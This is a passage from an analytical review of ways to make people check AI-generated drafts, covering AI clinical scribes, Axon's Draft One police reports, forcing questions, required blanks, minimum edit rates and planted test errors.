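Physicians changed something in about 85% of the notes with edit data but took points off only 32% of the drafts they rated. The two sets of notes were not the same, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the editing was for style, to add information or to fix trivial errors. This is one reason the edit rate would make a poor target.

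The oddest results came from the ear, nose and throat specialists, who gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they rated. Yet in the 21 of their notes with edit data, they changed a median of 34.4% of the words, compared with 8.3% for family doctors. They may have rewritten drafts they considered accurate, or corrected errors without reporting them in the survey. Someone would have to read the edits to find out which.

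### What the pilot leaves open

The pilot was designed to assess the software. It cannot show whether rating drafts made physicians check them more carefully, because it had no comparison group that used the scribe without rating its drafts. No one else compared the drafts with the recordings, so it is unclear how many errors the physicians overlooked. They filled in the survey a median of 3.9 hours after the visit and may have forgotten some of what the patient said by then.

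Most physicians also rated fewer drafts than requested, with a median of 11 out of 20 despite regular reminders. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased the results. If physicians skipped the survey on their busiest days, the drafts they checked least are probably missing. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* has a similar limitation, because its safety evidence came from clinicians who audited a random selection of their own notes.

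A physician who saw 20 patients a day and took 38 seconds to rate each draft would spend nearly 13 minutes a day on ratings, about as much time as clinicians saved in the largest scribe study that Raka and colleagues discuss. Rating a sample of drafts is more realistic, but it gives reviewers no reason to check the rest.

### Whether having to give a rating makes people check

No published experiment seems to compare how many errors reviewers catch with and without a required rating. The closest is a small test in *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025). Participants answered 30 science questions, saw a simulated AI's answer to each one and could then change their own. After every question, one group also reported how much they trusted the AI.

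| | Reported their trust | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 61.9% | 60.2% |
| Overreliance (switching to the AI's answer when it was wrong) | 34.8% | 37.2% |
| Underreliance (not switching when it was right) | 40.7% | 42.0% |

Srinivasan and Thomason conclude that performance stayed largely the same. All three differences favour the group that gave ratings, but with about 30 people per group they could easily be due to chance. Participants rated the AI in general, after seeing the correct answer, so they had no reason to go back and check anything. Asking people about errors in a particular draft before they approve it might help more.

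Asking for a rating can even make people do worse. *Sophisticated Statistics Cannot Compensate for Method Effects If Quantifiable Structure Is Compromised* describes an experiment in which senior managers solved 36 reasoning puzzles. Those who rated their confidence after each puzzle did significantly worse overall than those who did not. In other studies the paper discusses, rating their confidence helped people who were already confident, but not those who weren't. Rating one's own confidence is quite different from rating a draft, so these results are mostly a reason not to assume that an extra question is harmless.

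Ratings may still help decide which drafts deserve a second look. In *EduPanel*, experts rated their agreement with each of the AI's assessments from 1 to 5, averaging 2.73 for planted errors and 3.85 for correct assessments. They caught bigger errors more often, giving a 1 or 2 to 29% of the assessments that the researchers had shifted by two points and 55% of those shifted by four.

Overall, the experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of the errors and disputed 10% of the correct assessments. Suppose reviewers did equally well on 1,000 drafts, 50 of them faulty. They would give low ratings to 22 of the faulty drafts and 95 of the 950 good ones. A second reviewer could then find 22 errors by examining 117 drafts instead of 1,000, but wouldn't see the other 28 faulty drafts. *EduPanel* had no group that worked without giving ratings, so it can't show whether rating helped the experts notice errors.

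### Habitual answers

Any benefit may also fade as the form becomes routine. The best evidence comes from health research in which people answer the same few questions about their mood or activities several times a day. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reviews what happens to the answers. In one study of 706 adults, response times fell by 32% over a week, which practice could explain. But in another study, the share of extremely fast answers, a sign of carelessness, rose from 3% to 8% over 49 rounds of questions in seven days. Some people also give the same answer to every question. Stone and colleagues stress that this does not happen in every study.

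Cook, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Relationship Between Ecological Momentary Assessment Methods, Sensed Behavior, and Responsiveness*, found the same tendency in data from 454 people in nine studies. In the second half of a study, people's answers varied less and were more often close to their own most common answer. Cook and colleagues count such answers as careless, though a person whose stress level is steady would also give them. People also responded less often when there were more questions, which is a reason to keep a rating form short.

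Careless answers would be even harder to recognise in ratings of drafts. In the Davis survey, physicians could finish fastest by answering no four times, since only a yes led to a question about severity. A physician who read carefully would have given about two thirds of the drafts the same score.

Long runs of perfect scores are more informative. If a careful reviewer gives 68% of drafts full marks, ten in a row should happen by chance only about one time in 50. But drafts may be better for some kinds of visit, so the 26 perfect scores from the ear, nose and throat specialists do not prove that they were careless. Stone and colleagues suggest adding questions that test whether people are paying attention. For a reviewer, the equivalent would be a draft with a known error, because full marks would show that the reviewer had missed the error or not looked.

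## Questions that must be answered before approval

A reviewer can rate a draft without checking it properly. Another way to prompt checking is to block approval until the reviewer does something that should make them think. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions, an idea they borrowed from fields such as medicine, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts doctors who are about to settle on the first diagnosis they think of.

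Software can get reviewers to check AI drafts in four main ways. It can make them wait, have them record their own judgement before they see the draft, require a written reason for accepting it, or ask a question about its content. A forcing question is any question that reviewers must answer before they can approve the draft. How well it works depends largely on whether they can answer it without checking.

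### An early test with AI advice

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing methods in an online experiment with 199 people. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients and suggested replacements. For a quarter of the meals, it left out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different one. Participants could discover the omission by comparing the list with the photograph.

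The forcing methods required participants to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The ordinary designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
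| Picked the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing methods helped when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did almost twice as well on those meals. Across all meals, forcing made no significant difference. The three methods also did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment does not show whether making people wait works better than having them choose first.

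Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The evidence is mainly correlational. Participants who liked or trusted the system less did better when the AI was wrong. Participants also rated whether they would like to use the system frequently, and the forcing methods averaged 3.62 out of 5 and the ordinary designs 3.78, which was not a significant difference. They found the forcing methods significantly more complex. An organisation should probably expect some complaints, but a method may not have to be unpopular to work.

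The benefit was also uneven. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who got both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance.

### Making the reviewer wait

Software can easily add a delay, but the reviewer decides how to use the time. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people used a chatbot that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to start answering. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, only five described using it productively, for example to reread the instructions. Another 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking.

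Participants rated answers from the same model as more thoughtful when they waited 9 or 20 seconds for them (6.09 and 6.11 out of 7) than when they waited 2 seconds (5.76). Tan and colleagues did not measure whether anyone caught errors. Still, the result is a reason to put the delay after the draft appears, since a delay beforehand might make the reviewer trust it more.

It probably also helps to give the reviewer something to check. *VArify* (2026) describes a tool that shows food scientists evidence before they reveal the AI's answer. In a small user study, one participant inspected the evidence first, as intended. Another found the sequence confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the control that revealed the answer.

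For a clinical note, the software could lock the approval button for 30 seconds while showing the draft beside the transcript. With 20 notes a day, this would add at most ten minutes to a clinician's day, and no time if they already spend at least 30 seconds on each note. But they could answer email during the 30 seconds instead of checking the note.

### Judging before seeing the draft

People who reach their own answer first can compare it with the AI's. A clinician could list the diagnosis, any changes to medication and the follow-up plan before the AI's note appears. Writing the whole note first would defeat the purpose of having a draft. The list might especially help with catching omissions, because the clinician writes it from memory of the visit. The experiments in which people judge before seeing the AI's answer have used simpler tasks than this.

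Making their own judgement first doesn't fully protect people from the AI's influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first on their own and then with an AI's estimate. On average, their second estimate was about halfway between their first and the AI's. The AI's estimate seemed to influence them more when they were under time pressure.

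Moving halfway between two estimates can be sensible when both are uncertain, but someone checking a draft often can't compromise in this way. A clinician who remembers one drug and reads another in the draft has to decide which is right, and may decide that their memory is wrong.

Judging first also takes time. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) compared people who could use a language model from the start of an essay task with people who began on their own. Those who began on their own tended to write better essays when they had enough time, but wrote worse ones when time was short. The experiment measured essay quality, not errors caught, but it suggests this method could work worst in the busiest clinics.

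### Giving a reason for accepting

The best evidence for a forcing question comes from an experiment in *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026). University students in a data science course each wrote a short proposal and then received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were deliberately bad. For example, one cited an invented theory and another recommended an irrelevant data source. In the main comparison, 129 students accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and about half of them, chosen at random, also had to write a reason for each decision.

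| | Decision only | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted the sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted all eight suggestions | 31% | 16% |

The students who gave reasons rejected more of the flawed suggestions and accepted about as many of the sound ones. Extra clicks alone did not seem to help. In a third group, who could accept everything at once, 32% did so, and about the same share of the students who had to decide on each suggestion also accepted them all.

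Many of the reasons were shallow, such as "it's reasonable", and some students pasted the same phrase several times. Only 14 of the 64 students who gave reasons rejected the invented theory and mentioned that it might be false. Another 18 rejected it only because it did not fit their argument. Someone who reasons that way would miss an invented symptom in a clinical note if it fit the diagnosis.

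Tao and colleagues could not separate the effect of writing a reason from the effect of spending longer. Among students who did not accept everything, the median time for all eight decisions was about two minutes without reasons and five minutes with them. Having to give a reason may also have hinted that something was wrong. Half the suggestions in the study were flawed, but a reviewer whose drafts are nearly always right might soon start giving the same reason every time.

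### Questions about the AI's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing questions on longer documents. For each of five writing tasks, their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and the draft that followed it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. One plan had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step and one had irrelevant steps.

The participants were in four groups. One group of 45 named an assumption behind the plan, 50 people imagined a step failing, 59 did both, and 60 had no question. One of the tasks went as follows:

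1. The participant reads an assignment to write a report for an app's design team, based on 971 words of user reviews.
2. The participant clicks a button, and the AI's six-step plan and 521-word draft appear. Step 5 is to emphasise the positive comments. This is the planted error, because many of the reviews are negative. Users complain that reminders vanish and notes fail to sync, but the draft describes "a largely positive user experience".
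3. The participant rates how close the plan and draft are to being ready.
4. To name an assumption, the participant picks at least one step of the plan and selects what it takes for granted. To imagine a failure, they pick the most critical step and describe what would happen if it failed or changed.
5. The participant rates the plan and draft again and writes feedback. The researchers then check whether the feedback identifies the error.

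Participants could answer either question without finding the error. Someone asked to name an assumption could choose step 1, select "User reviews can be categorized into meaningful themes" and never think about step 5. In the other group, "No impact" was an acceptable answer. Neither question had a right answer or required participants to open the reviews.

Those who did choose step 5 were shown a list of possible assumptions that included "Highlighting positives maintains team confidence and that is most important", which comes close to pointing out the error. Any benefit may therefore have come partly from the wording of the options.

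### What the plan questions achieved

People who named assumptions overrelied on the faulty plans and drafts significantly less than people who imagined a failure (p = 0.008), but did not differ significantly from people who were asked no question. The experiment therefore showed only that naming assumptions worked better than imagining a failure. The abstract says that naming assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance without increasing cognitive load", which could suggest that it also worked better than asking no question. People who imagined a failure had the highest rate of overreliance of the four groups, although they did not differ significantly from people who were asked no question.

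Ghosh and colleagues also used a statistical model to adjust for differences between participants and between tasks. The model estimated the odds that someone's feedback was accurate, meaning that it correctly identified an error or correctly found none. Naming assumptions was associated with lower odds of accurate feedback than having no question (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002).

This is the opposite of the unadjusted results, in which people who named assumptions gave the most accurate feedback. Yet the appendix describes the low figure as a sign that these people made fewer mistakes. That would make sense if the researchers had accidentally coded mistakes as 1 and accurate feedback as 0. The last column below shows what the adjusted figures would then mean.

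| Group | Accuracy as published | Accuracy if the coding was reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Named an assumption | 33% | 67% |
| Answered both questions | 42% | 58% |
| No question | 52% | 48% |
| Imagined a failure | 58% | 42% |

Other results also suggest a reversal. Before adjustment, feedback was less accurate on tasks with planted errors, but in the model it was more accurate on them. The model also links open-minded thinking with lower accuracy, which would be surprising. A coding error is the likely explanation, but it is unconfirmed because the paper does not mention one.

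Even with the coding reversed, it would be unclear whether asking people to name assumptions works better than asking them no question. The difference between the two groups was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.33).

Participants' opinions were a poor guide to what worked. People who answered both questions rated them significantly more helpful than people who answered only one rated theirs, but they did not overrely significantly less than any other group, so combining the questions had no clear benefit. According to the abstract, people also found imagining a failure more helpful than naming assumptions, but the difference in ratings was not significant.

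### Questions that need the source material

Ghosh and colleagues credit Buçinca and colleagues with showing that asking reviewers why a draft could be wrong reduces overreliance, but none of the designs in the 2021 experiment included that question. A reviewer could also answer it with a general remark about AI making mistakes.

If the answer to a question is not in the draft and the reviewer cannot guess it, the question is hard to answer without checking. "Is this accurate?" is a poor question because the reviewer can guess the answer. If 5% of drafts are faulty, a reviewer who always says yes will be right 95% of the time.

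| Question | Quickest way to answer it |
|---|---|
| Is this accurate? | Click "yes" |
| Why are you approving this note? | Write "Looks fine" |
| Which drug does the note mention? | Copy the name from the note |
| What did the patient say they use on their skin, and when in the recording did they say it? | Find that part of the recording |

The question about the drug in the note makes the reviewer read the draft, while the question about the recording also makes them compare the draft with what was said. If the patient said "Cetraben" and the draft has "cetirizine", a reviewer who copies from the draft will give the wrong name and won't know when the drug was mentioned. A reviewer who finds that moment in the recording will hear the error.

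To ask a question about a recording, the organisation must still have the recording and a correct answer to check responses against. Software could take that answer from the transcript, but if the speech recognition got a drug's name wrong, the answer would be wrong too. Asking when in the recording the drug is mentioned at least lets a supervisor listen to the same passage later.

The software could speed up the search by showing the relevant passage. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers that contained known errors. Those shown passages retrieved from the source document did about as well as those given the whole document, and worked faster. Those shown an AI's explanation of whether the source supported the answer were also fast, but they relied on it too much and were less accurate.

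Catching omissions requires questions that start from the source material. A reviewer who has to answer "Which allergies did the patient mention?" can notice that the draft left them out, whereas "Is the allergy section correct?" is only useful if the draft has an allergy section.

Each question covers only a small part of the draft. If a note contains 20 facts and one is wrong, a question about a randomly chosen fact has a 5% chance of leading the reviewer to the error, and three questions about different facts have a 15% chance. Questions about allergies and medication should do better, since Fox and colleagues found more errors there than anywhere else. But if the questions are always about those topics, reviewers may learn to check nothing else.

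Strong questions also take longer to answer. If each lookup takes 30 seconds, three questions on each of 20 notes would add half an hour to a clinician's day, probably more than the scribe saves. An organisation could reduce this time by asking one question per note, or by asking only about notes that change a patient's treatment.

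## Required edits and blanks to fill in

Software can also make a draft unusable until the reviewer has changed it. It can leave blanks for reviewers to fill in, require a minimum amount of editing, or make reviewers write the most important passages themselves. Unlike answers to forcing questions, these changes become part of the document.

| Design | What the reviewer must do | In use for AI drafts? | Quickest way to comply |
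|---|---|---|---|
| Blanks | Supply information the AI lacked | Yes, in Draft One | Delete the blank |
| Minimum editing | Change a set amount of text | Yes, as an optional setting in Draft One | Swap words for synonyms |
| Rewriting by hand | Write key passages in their own words | There seems to be no published example | Retype the AI's sentence |

Hundreds of American police departments use Draft One, Axon's system for drafting police reports. People used blanks before AI drafts existed. Transcriptionists left them in the dictated notes that Zhou and colleagues studied, but physicians could sign a note without filling them in.

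The closest method to rewriting by hand is not using AI for serious cases. When Axon launched Draft One, its default settings excluded felonies and incidents with an arrest, according to Police Magazine's *Axon Introduces AI-Powered, Automated Police Reporting Tool* (2024). Officers would have to write those reports themselves unless their department changed the setting.

### From the body camera to the report

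Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the process. In a department that keeps its reports in another company's system, it goes as follows:

1. The officer stops recording. The audio uploads, software transcribes it, and Draft One can write a draft five minutes later.
2. The officer selects one or more recordings and enters the type of incident, the severity of the charge and whether there was an arrest. They also choose a length, from about 200 words to 600–800.
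3. The officer can speak or type extra details for the AI to work into the draft, or skip this step.
4. The officer reads a preview and either inserts the draft into an editor or discards it. The editor shows the recording and its transcript beside the text.
5. The officer corrects the text and deals with the blanks, which are bracketed statements marked "INSERT".
6. The officer types their name under a statement that the report is accurate, then copies the text into the police report.

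Draft One works only from the transcript and any details the officer adds, so it can't include what the officer saw but nobody mentioned. It leaves a blank where the report needs something missing from the audio. In a report on a suspected drunk driver, for example, the officer might have to fill in how steady the driver was on their feet. Trying to submit the report with a blank still in it brings up an error message. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2025) already described both the blanks and the minimum-editing setting.

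The third step may be as useful as the blanks, because the officer recounts the incident before seeing the draft. But the step is optional, and Axon presents it as a way to get a better draft.

Axon also advises officers to describe what they see aloud while the camera is recording. This gives the AI more information, but it should also leave fewer blanks for the officer to fill in from memory afterwards.

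### Deleting a blank instead of filling it

On a page for customers, Axon says officers "must manually fill in these blanks" before they can copy or submit the text. Axon was more exact in its launch announcement, which Police Magazine reported as requiring officers to edit each placeholder "by either adding more information or removing the placeholder". EFF, a digital rights group that investigated Draft One through public records, also found that officers can quickly delete the blanks. The software therefore seems to check only that the brackets are gone, so an officer could presumably also type "unknown" in every blank.

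Deleting a blank can be reasonable. The blank may call for a detail that is irrelevant or that the officer never saw, and an officer who had to fill it in anyway might make something up. A department could let officers delete blanks but record each deletion, so that a supervisor could talk to an officer who deletes nearly all of them.

The controls on copying have a gap too. An officer can copy up to half of the draft, 250 characters at a time, before having to sign anything. For a 2,500-character draft, that is five copies. It is unclear from the user guide whether the software checks these partial copies for leftover blanks.

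The safeguards meant to deter officers from submitting AI drafts without reading them have also failed. EFF reports that Axon told the police department in Frederick, Colorado, about a bug that had let officers bypass them on at least three occasions. EFF does not report which safeguard failed or whether the three reports contained errors. Three is a small number for a product this widely used, since one Florida sheriff's office alone produced more than 3,000 Draft One reports in about four months. But even without a bug, officers can avoid thinking about the blanks, because they are allowed to delete them.

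### Whether the drafts save time

If drafting with AI saves officers a lot of time, they could spend some of it checking the drafts. Fradella and White (2026) call the early evidence on the technology "unpromising" in *AI is writing police reports*, and researchers have measured its effect on time better than its other effects.

*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which 42 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, were assigned to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. The trial collected 755 reports and measured only the time from opening a report to submitting it for review. Draft One made no significant difference to that time, either in the trial or in a second analysis of 6,084 reports over a year.

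| Reports included | Number | Estimated effect of Draft One | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 755 | 29.7 minutes shorter | 107 minutes shorter to 48 longer |
| All but the longest 5% | 717 | 2.9 minutes longer | 4 minutes shorter to 10 longer |
| Under an hour | 496 | 0.4 minutes longer | 3 minutes shorter to 4 longer |

The intervals follow from the standard errors that Adams and colleagues published. The first row is too imprecise to rule out a large saving, because a few reports took an extremely long time. The second row leaves out the longest reports and is more informative. Its reports took about 47 minutes on average without AI, and a saving of much more than four minutes looks unlikely. This row could miss a saving on the longest reports, but its result is far smaller than the 82% reduction that a Fort Collins police sergeant reported in Axon's launch announcement.

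Adams and colleagues suggest that the narrative is only part of the work, since officers also have to enter details of every person and piece of property. Many officers already used templates for common offences, and filling in Draft One's blanks may not differ much from filling in a template.

The trial can't show how carefully officers checked the drafts. Careful checking could have used up the time that drafting saved, or there may have been little time to save. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial. EFF reports that the deputy chief partly blamed the disappointing time savings on the time officers spent reviewing drafts, which at least suggests that officers there were reading them.

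Hertfordshire police piloted an AI tool that turned interviews with victims of domestic abuse into witness statements, and it did no better. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, quotes Adams on a British study in which the tool added 18.5 minutes per incident. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* also reports that the tool's statements were less readable than the ones officers wrote, and that some contained invented content.

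In Axon's Form One, the AI fills in the blanks and the officer checks them. Techdirt, summarising a Forbes investigation, describes complaints from officers in Lafayette who had tested it for seven months. One wrote that a form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes because of all the errors. Form One got names and number plates wrong even when someone had stated them clearly on camera. These are individual complaints from emails, so they do not show how common the problem was.

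### Errors in reports that officers have reviewed

The best evidence on the quality of finished reports comes from a later experiment by Adams and other researchers. They had 92 police supervisors rate 80 reports from a randomised trial without knowing which ones involved AI. The supervisors had approved reports for almost 22 years on average. According to the ACLU, officers had used Draft One for 20 of the 80 reports.

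The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as significantly less accurate (p = 0.038). According to Adams, accuracy fell from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. The supervisors also gave these reports lower scores for completeness, but the published summary gives a significant difference only for accuracy. Yet they approved about 22% of reports whether or not AI had helped to write them.

The completeness scores matter because the blanks are supposed to make up for what the microphone misses. If the difference is real, the officers did not add enough. But accuracy was one of six qualities tested, so its p-value of 0.038 could well be a chance result. All six differences went against the AI, but the same people scored all six, so the findings are not independent. The supervisors' overall scores did not differ. The experiment also measured how accurate the reports seemed to supervisors,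 rather than counting errors against the recordings.

The best-known individual case is from Heber City, Utah, where a draft report stated that an officer had turned into a frog. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) recounts that the body camera had picked up Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. The department was testing Draft One alongside a competitor, Code Four, and local television attributed the report to Draft One. "That's when we learned the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports," a sergeant said. The department kept using AI but added more review.

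SmarterArticles, a blog, calls this the safest error the technology can make, because nobody would approve it. Its example of a dangerous error is a report that says a suspect reached "into" his waistband when he actually reached "toward" it.

A real error of this kind came to light in Australia in October 2026. Fradella and White describe a draft that stated that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. On the body-camera footage, the woman said there had been no threats. Police were testing Draft One on an old case, and an officer found the error by going back to the footage. Reading the draft alone would probably not have revealed it, since an earlier threat is plausible when someone has a hidden gun.

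Prosecutors in King County, Washington, gave another example when they told local police not to use AI for reports. Route Fifty's *Slow approach to law enforcement AI could combat errors and bias* (2025) quotes their memo, which describes an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who was not at the scene. The memo doesn't make clear whether an officer had already signed the report. These examples include only errors that somebody noticed, so they can't show how many go unnoticed.

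### Why the edit rate makes a poor target

Software can enforce a minimum amount of editing because it can count changed words. If a police department using Axon's Draft One makes the minimum compulsory, an officer who has changed too little gets an error message. If the department only recommends a minimum, the officer sees a pop-up but can submit the report anyway. Axon describes the compulsory version as a way to ensure that officers read and revise the draft.

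Suppose a clinic required clinicians to change 10% of every note, and a 300-word draft gave a drug's dose as 75 mg when the clinician had said 25 mg.

| What the clinician does | Words changed | Edit rate | Meets the minimum? | Wrong dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewords a few sentences for style | 30 | 10% | Yes | Still there |
| Corrects one digit of the dose | 1 | 0.3% | No | Gone |
| Corrects the dose and rewords a few sentences | 30 | 10% | Yes | Gone |

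A clinician who fixes the dose error still has to change another 29 words before the software will accept the note, while one who never looked at the dose can meet the requirement by swapping synonyms. The Australian error would also have taken only a word or two to fix.

A minimum also forces people to change text that was right. In the earlier worked example, 950 of 1,000 drafts were correct. If each is 300 words long, a 10% minimum means changing 28,500 words in those correct drafts. If one in a thousand of those changes introduces an error, reviewers create about 28 new errors, nearly as many as the 30 faulty drafts they catch at a detection rate of 60%. The one-in-a-thousand error rate is invented, and reviewers would have made some of those edits anyway, but the problem gets worse as drafts improve.

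People often edit at least 9% of a text without being told to. Physicians in the Davis pilot would have met a 9% minimum on about half of their notes with no extra editing. A much lower minimum would be less of a burden, but a reviewer could meet it by changing a word or two.

Research on AI-drafted replies to patients shows that the amount of editing reveals little about whether people caught the errors. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies. In one, clinicians used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing, but the study measured how often they used the drafts and how much they changed them, not how many errors they removed. In another study, about 7% of drafts for simulated cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death. At that rate, a clinician with 100 drafts needs to find about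 seven dangerous ones, and changing a tenth of the words in every draft is a poor way to do that.

### What a blank can and cannot draw attention to

The case for blanks is much better than the case for a minimum amount of editing. A reviewer can meet a minimum without knowing anything about the incident, but filling in a good blank honestly takes knowledge that only the reviewer has. To describe how a driver was standing, an officer has to think back to the roadside, and may then notice that the next sentence does not match what they remember.

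Blanks also help with omissions. A blank puts the gap on the page, though only if the software has recognised that something is missing.

A blank can also prevent errors. Fox and colleagues found physical examinations recorded in notes of telephone calls. An AI scribe that left the examination section blank unless the clinician had described an examination aloud would not have invented those findings, however carelessly the clinician reviewed the note.

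The main objection is that reviewers will look at the blanks and ignore the sentences around them. Draft One makes this easy, since one click inside the brackets selects the whole blank for the officer to type over. The calculation is the same as for questions about single facts. If one sentence in a report of 20 is wrong, an officer who reads only the three sentences with blanks has a 15% chance of reading it, and would still have to notice the error.

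The true chance may well be lower, because blanks and false statements tend to be in different places. Draft One inserts a blank where it lacks information. In Heber City and Australia, the recordings contained dialogue about the subject, which the AI turned into false statements, so there was no missing information for a blank to mark. Blanks are therefore likely to help more with adding missing facts than with removing false ones.

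Checking a draft from memory also has limits. Fortune (2024) describes a police sergeant in Oklahoma City who called his AI draft "100% accurate". It included the colour of a car the suspects had run from, which another officer had mentioned but the sergeant did not remember hearing. He would have needed the recording to check it.

One way to answer the objection would be to leave a blank for something the AI does have. The software could remove the dose from a clinical note, ask the clinician to enter it, and compare the answer with the draft. If the two differed, it could play the relevant part of the recording. The software would have to prevent the clinician from deleting the blank or seeing the AI's version before answering. This would check only the facts that the software removed, but those could be the ones where errors are most dangerous, such as doses and allergies.

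### The missing comparison

No published study seems to compare how many errors reviewers catch with and without required edits. The Manchester trial compared Draft One with no AI, so it could not have isolated the effect of the blanks even if it had counted errors. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) found that earlier evaluations of AI tools for body-camera footage had judged the tools on adoption and time saved, without checking whether the events the tools reported were in the recordings.

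The comparison would not be hard to make, because departments can already turn Draft One's minimum-editing setting on or off. Researchers could give officers the same drafts with known errors, turn the setting on for half of the officers, and count how many errors each group corrected and how many correct statements each group made wrong. A third group could get drafts with blanks they couldn't delete.

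Until someone does this, the closest evidence is Tao and colleagues' experiment with students, in which written reasons helped but extra clicks did not seem to. Requiring a minimum amount of editing is more like the extra clicks, because a reviewer can meet the requirement without thinking about whether the draft is true. A blank that only the reviewer can fill is more like the written reasons, if the reviewer can't delete it.

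## Planting errors to test whether reviewers are checking

Planted errors are harder to get round than a minimum amount of editing, which an officer can meet without finding any mistakes, because the officer has to find a planted error to correct it. The organisation also knows what it planted and where, so it can calculate a detection rate for those errors without having anyone compare hundreds of drafts with recordings.

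A clinic could test its reviewers like this:

1. The clinic chooses a type of error that its AI scribe really makes, such as a swapped drug name, and decides what share of notes will contain one.
2. Software changes "Cetraben" to "cetirizine" in one note and stores the original wording.
3. The clinician reviews the note as usual and approves it.
4. The software records whether the clinician corrected the drug name, and restores the original wording if not.
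5. Before the note enters the patient's record, the software shows the clinician the planted error and asks them to look over the note again.

The original wording has to be right, or step 4 puts a real error back. In the last step, clinicians get feedback on errors they missed and might otherwise never hear about.

### Draft One's obvious errors

In OFFICER Magazine's *Reporting Live* (2024), a product manager for Axon's Draft One described an optional feature that can "sprinkle in obvious errors" for the officer to remove. Examples in Axon's user guide include a spy network that turns out to be a group of highly trained squirrels and a convicted criminal who has to walk the plank in a community pool.

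Draft One adds these sentences when the officer inserts the draft into the editor, so they do not appear in the preview. The officer must delete them before submitting or copying the report. If the department has set a minimum amount of editing, deleting these sentences does not count towards it.

The feature tests whether officers read the draft, but they can spot a planted squirrel without comparing the draft with the recording. Real errors are often less obvious. Westword's *RoboCop on Patrol* describes a demonstration in Arvada, Colorado, in which an intern pretended to report a stolen car. She spelled out her invented surname as "Martines", but Draft One wrote "Martinez" and changed her vape pen to a "bank pen". The officer caught both mistakes, but he had only just spoken to her. An officer who was skimming the draft for nonsense could easily miss "Martinez".

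Blocking reports that still contain planted errors also makes the feature less useful for measuring whether officers check the text. An officer could try to submit a report unread and look for the errors only if the software refuses it. Both careful and careless officers will have removed every planted error by the time the software accepts their reports. Recording which errors remained at the first attempt to submit would help distinguish the two groups, but the audit entries that Axon lists do not include this. Departments can choose to keep the AI's original draft, but Draft One saves that version before it adds the errors, and it does not save the officer's edits.

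The ACLU's main criticism is that few departments want the feature. *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024) calls it a "purported" safeguard and quotes Axon's chief executive as admitting that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it". Stanley also warns that AI can slant a report without making an explicit error, perhaps in ways the officer doesn't notice. Finding a nonsense sentence is no evidence that an officer would notice such a slant.

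### How many departments switch it on

Nobody seems to have published a national count of the police departments that use this feature. Westword reports that police in Frederick and Wheat Ridge, Colorado, use it, while police in Arvada and Westminster have turned it off. Four departments in one state are too few to estimate national use.

EFF filed records requests asking dozens of departments for their Draft One settings, among other things. Some provided them, but others claimed an exemption under public records laws. Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025) covers a Mother Jones investigation into departments that had turned off safeguards, but it focuses on tools that disclose the use of AI and gives no figure for planted errors. The chief executive's remark, which dates from 2024 or earlier, remains the best evidence that most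 departments leave the feature off.

### Planted weapons in airport X-rays

Airports were planting test items long before AI wrote police reports. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item to the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and immediately learns whether the software planted an item. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. If not, staff inspect the bag further.

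*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyses about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. It also uses the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners.

Screeners who found more of the planted images did better in the covert tests. A screener who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item. But screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for planted ones, so the planted images were useful for comparing screeners but made detection look better than it was. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues discuss found a moderate link between planted-image scores and covert-test results in one set of data and none in another.

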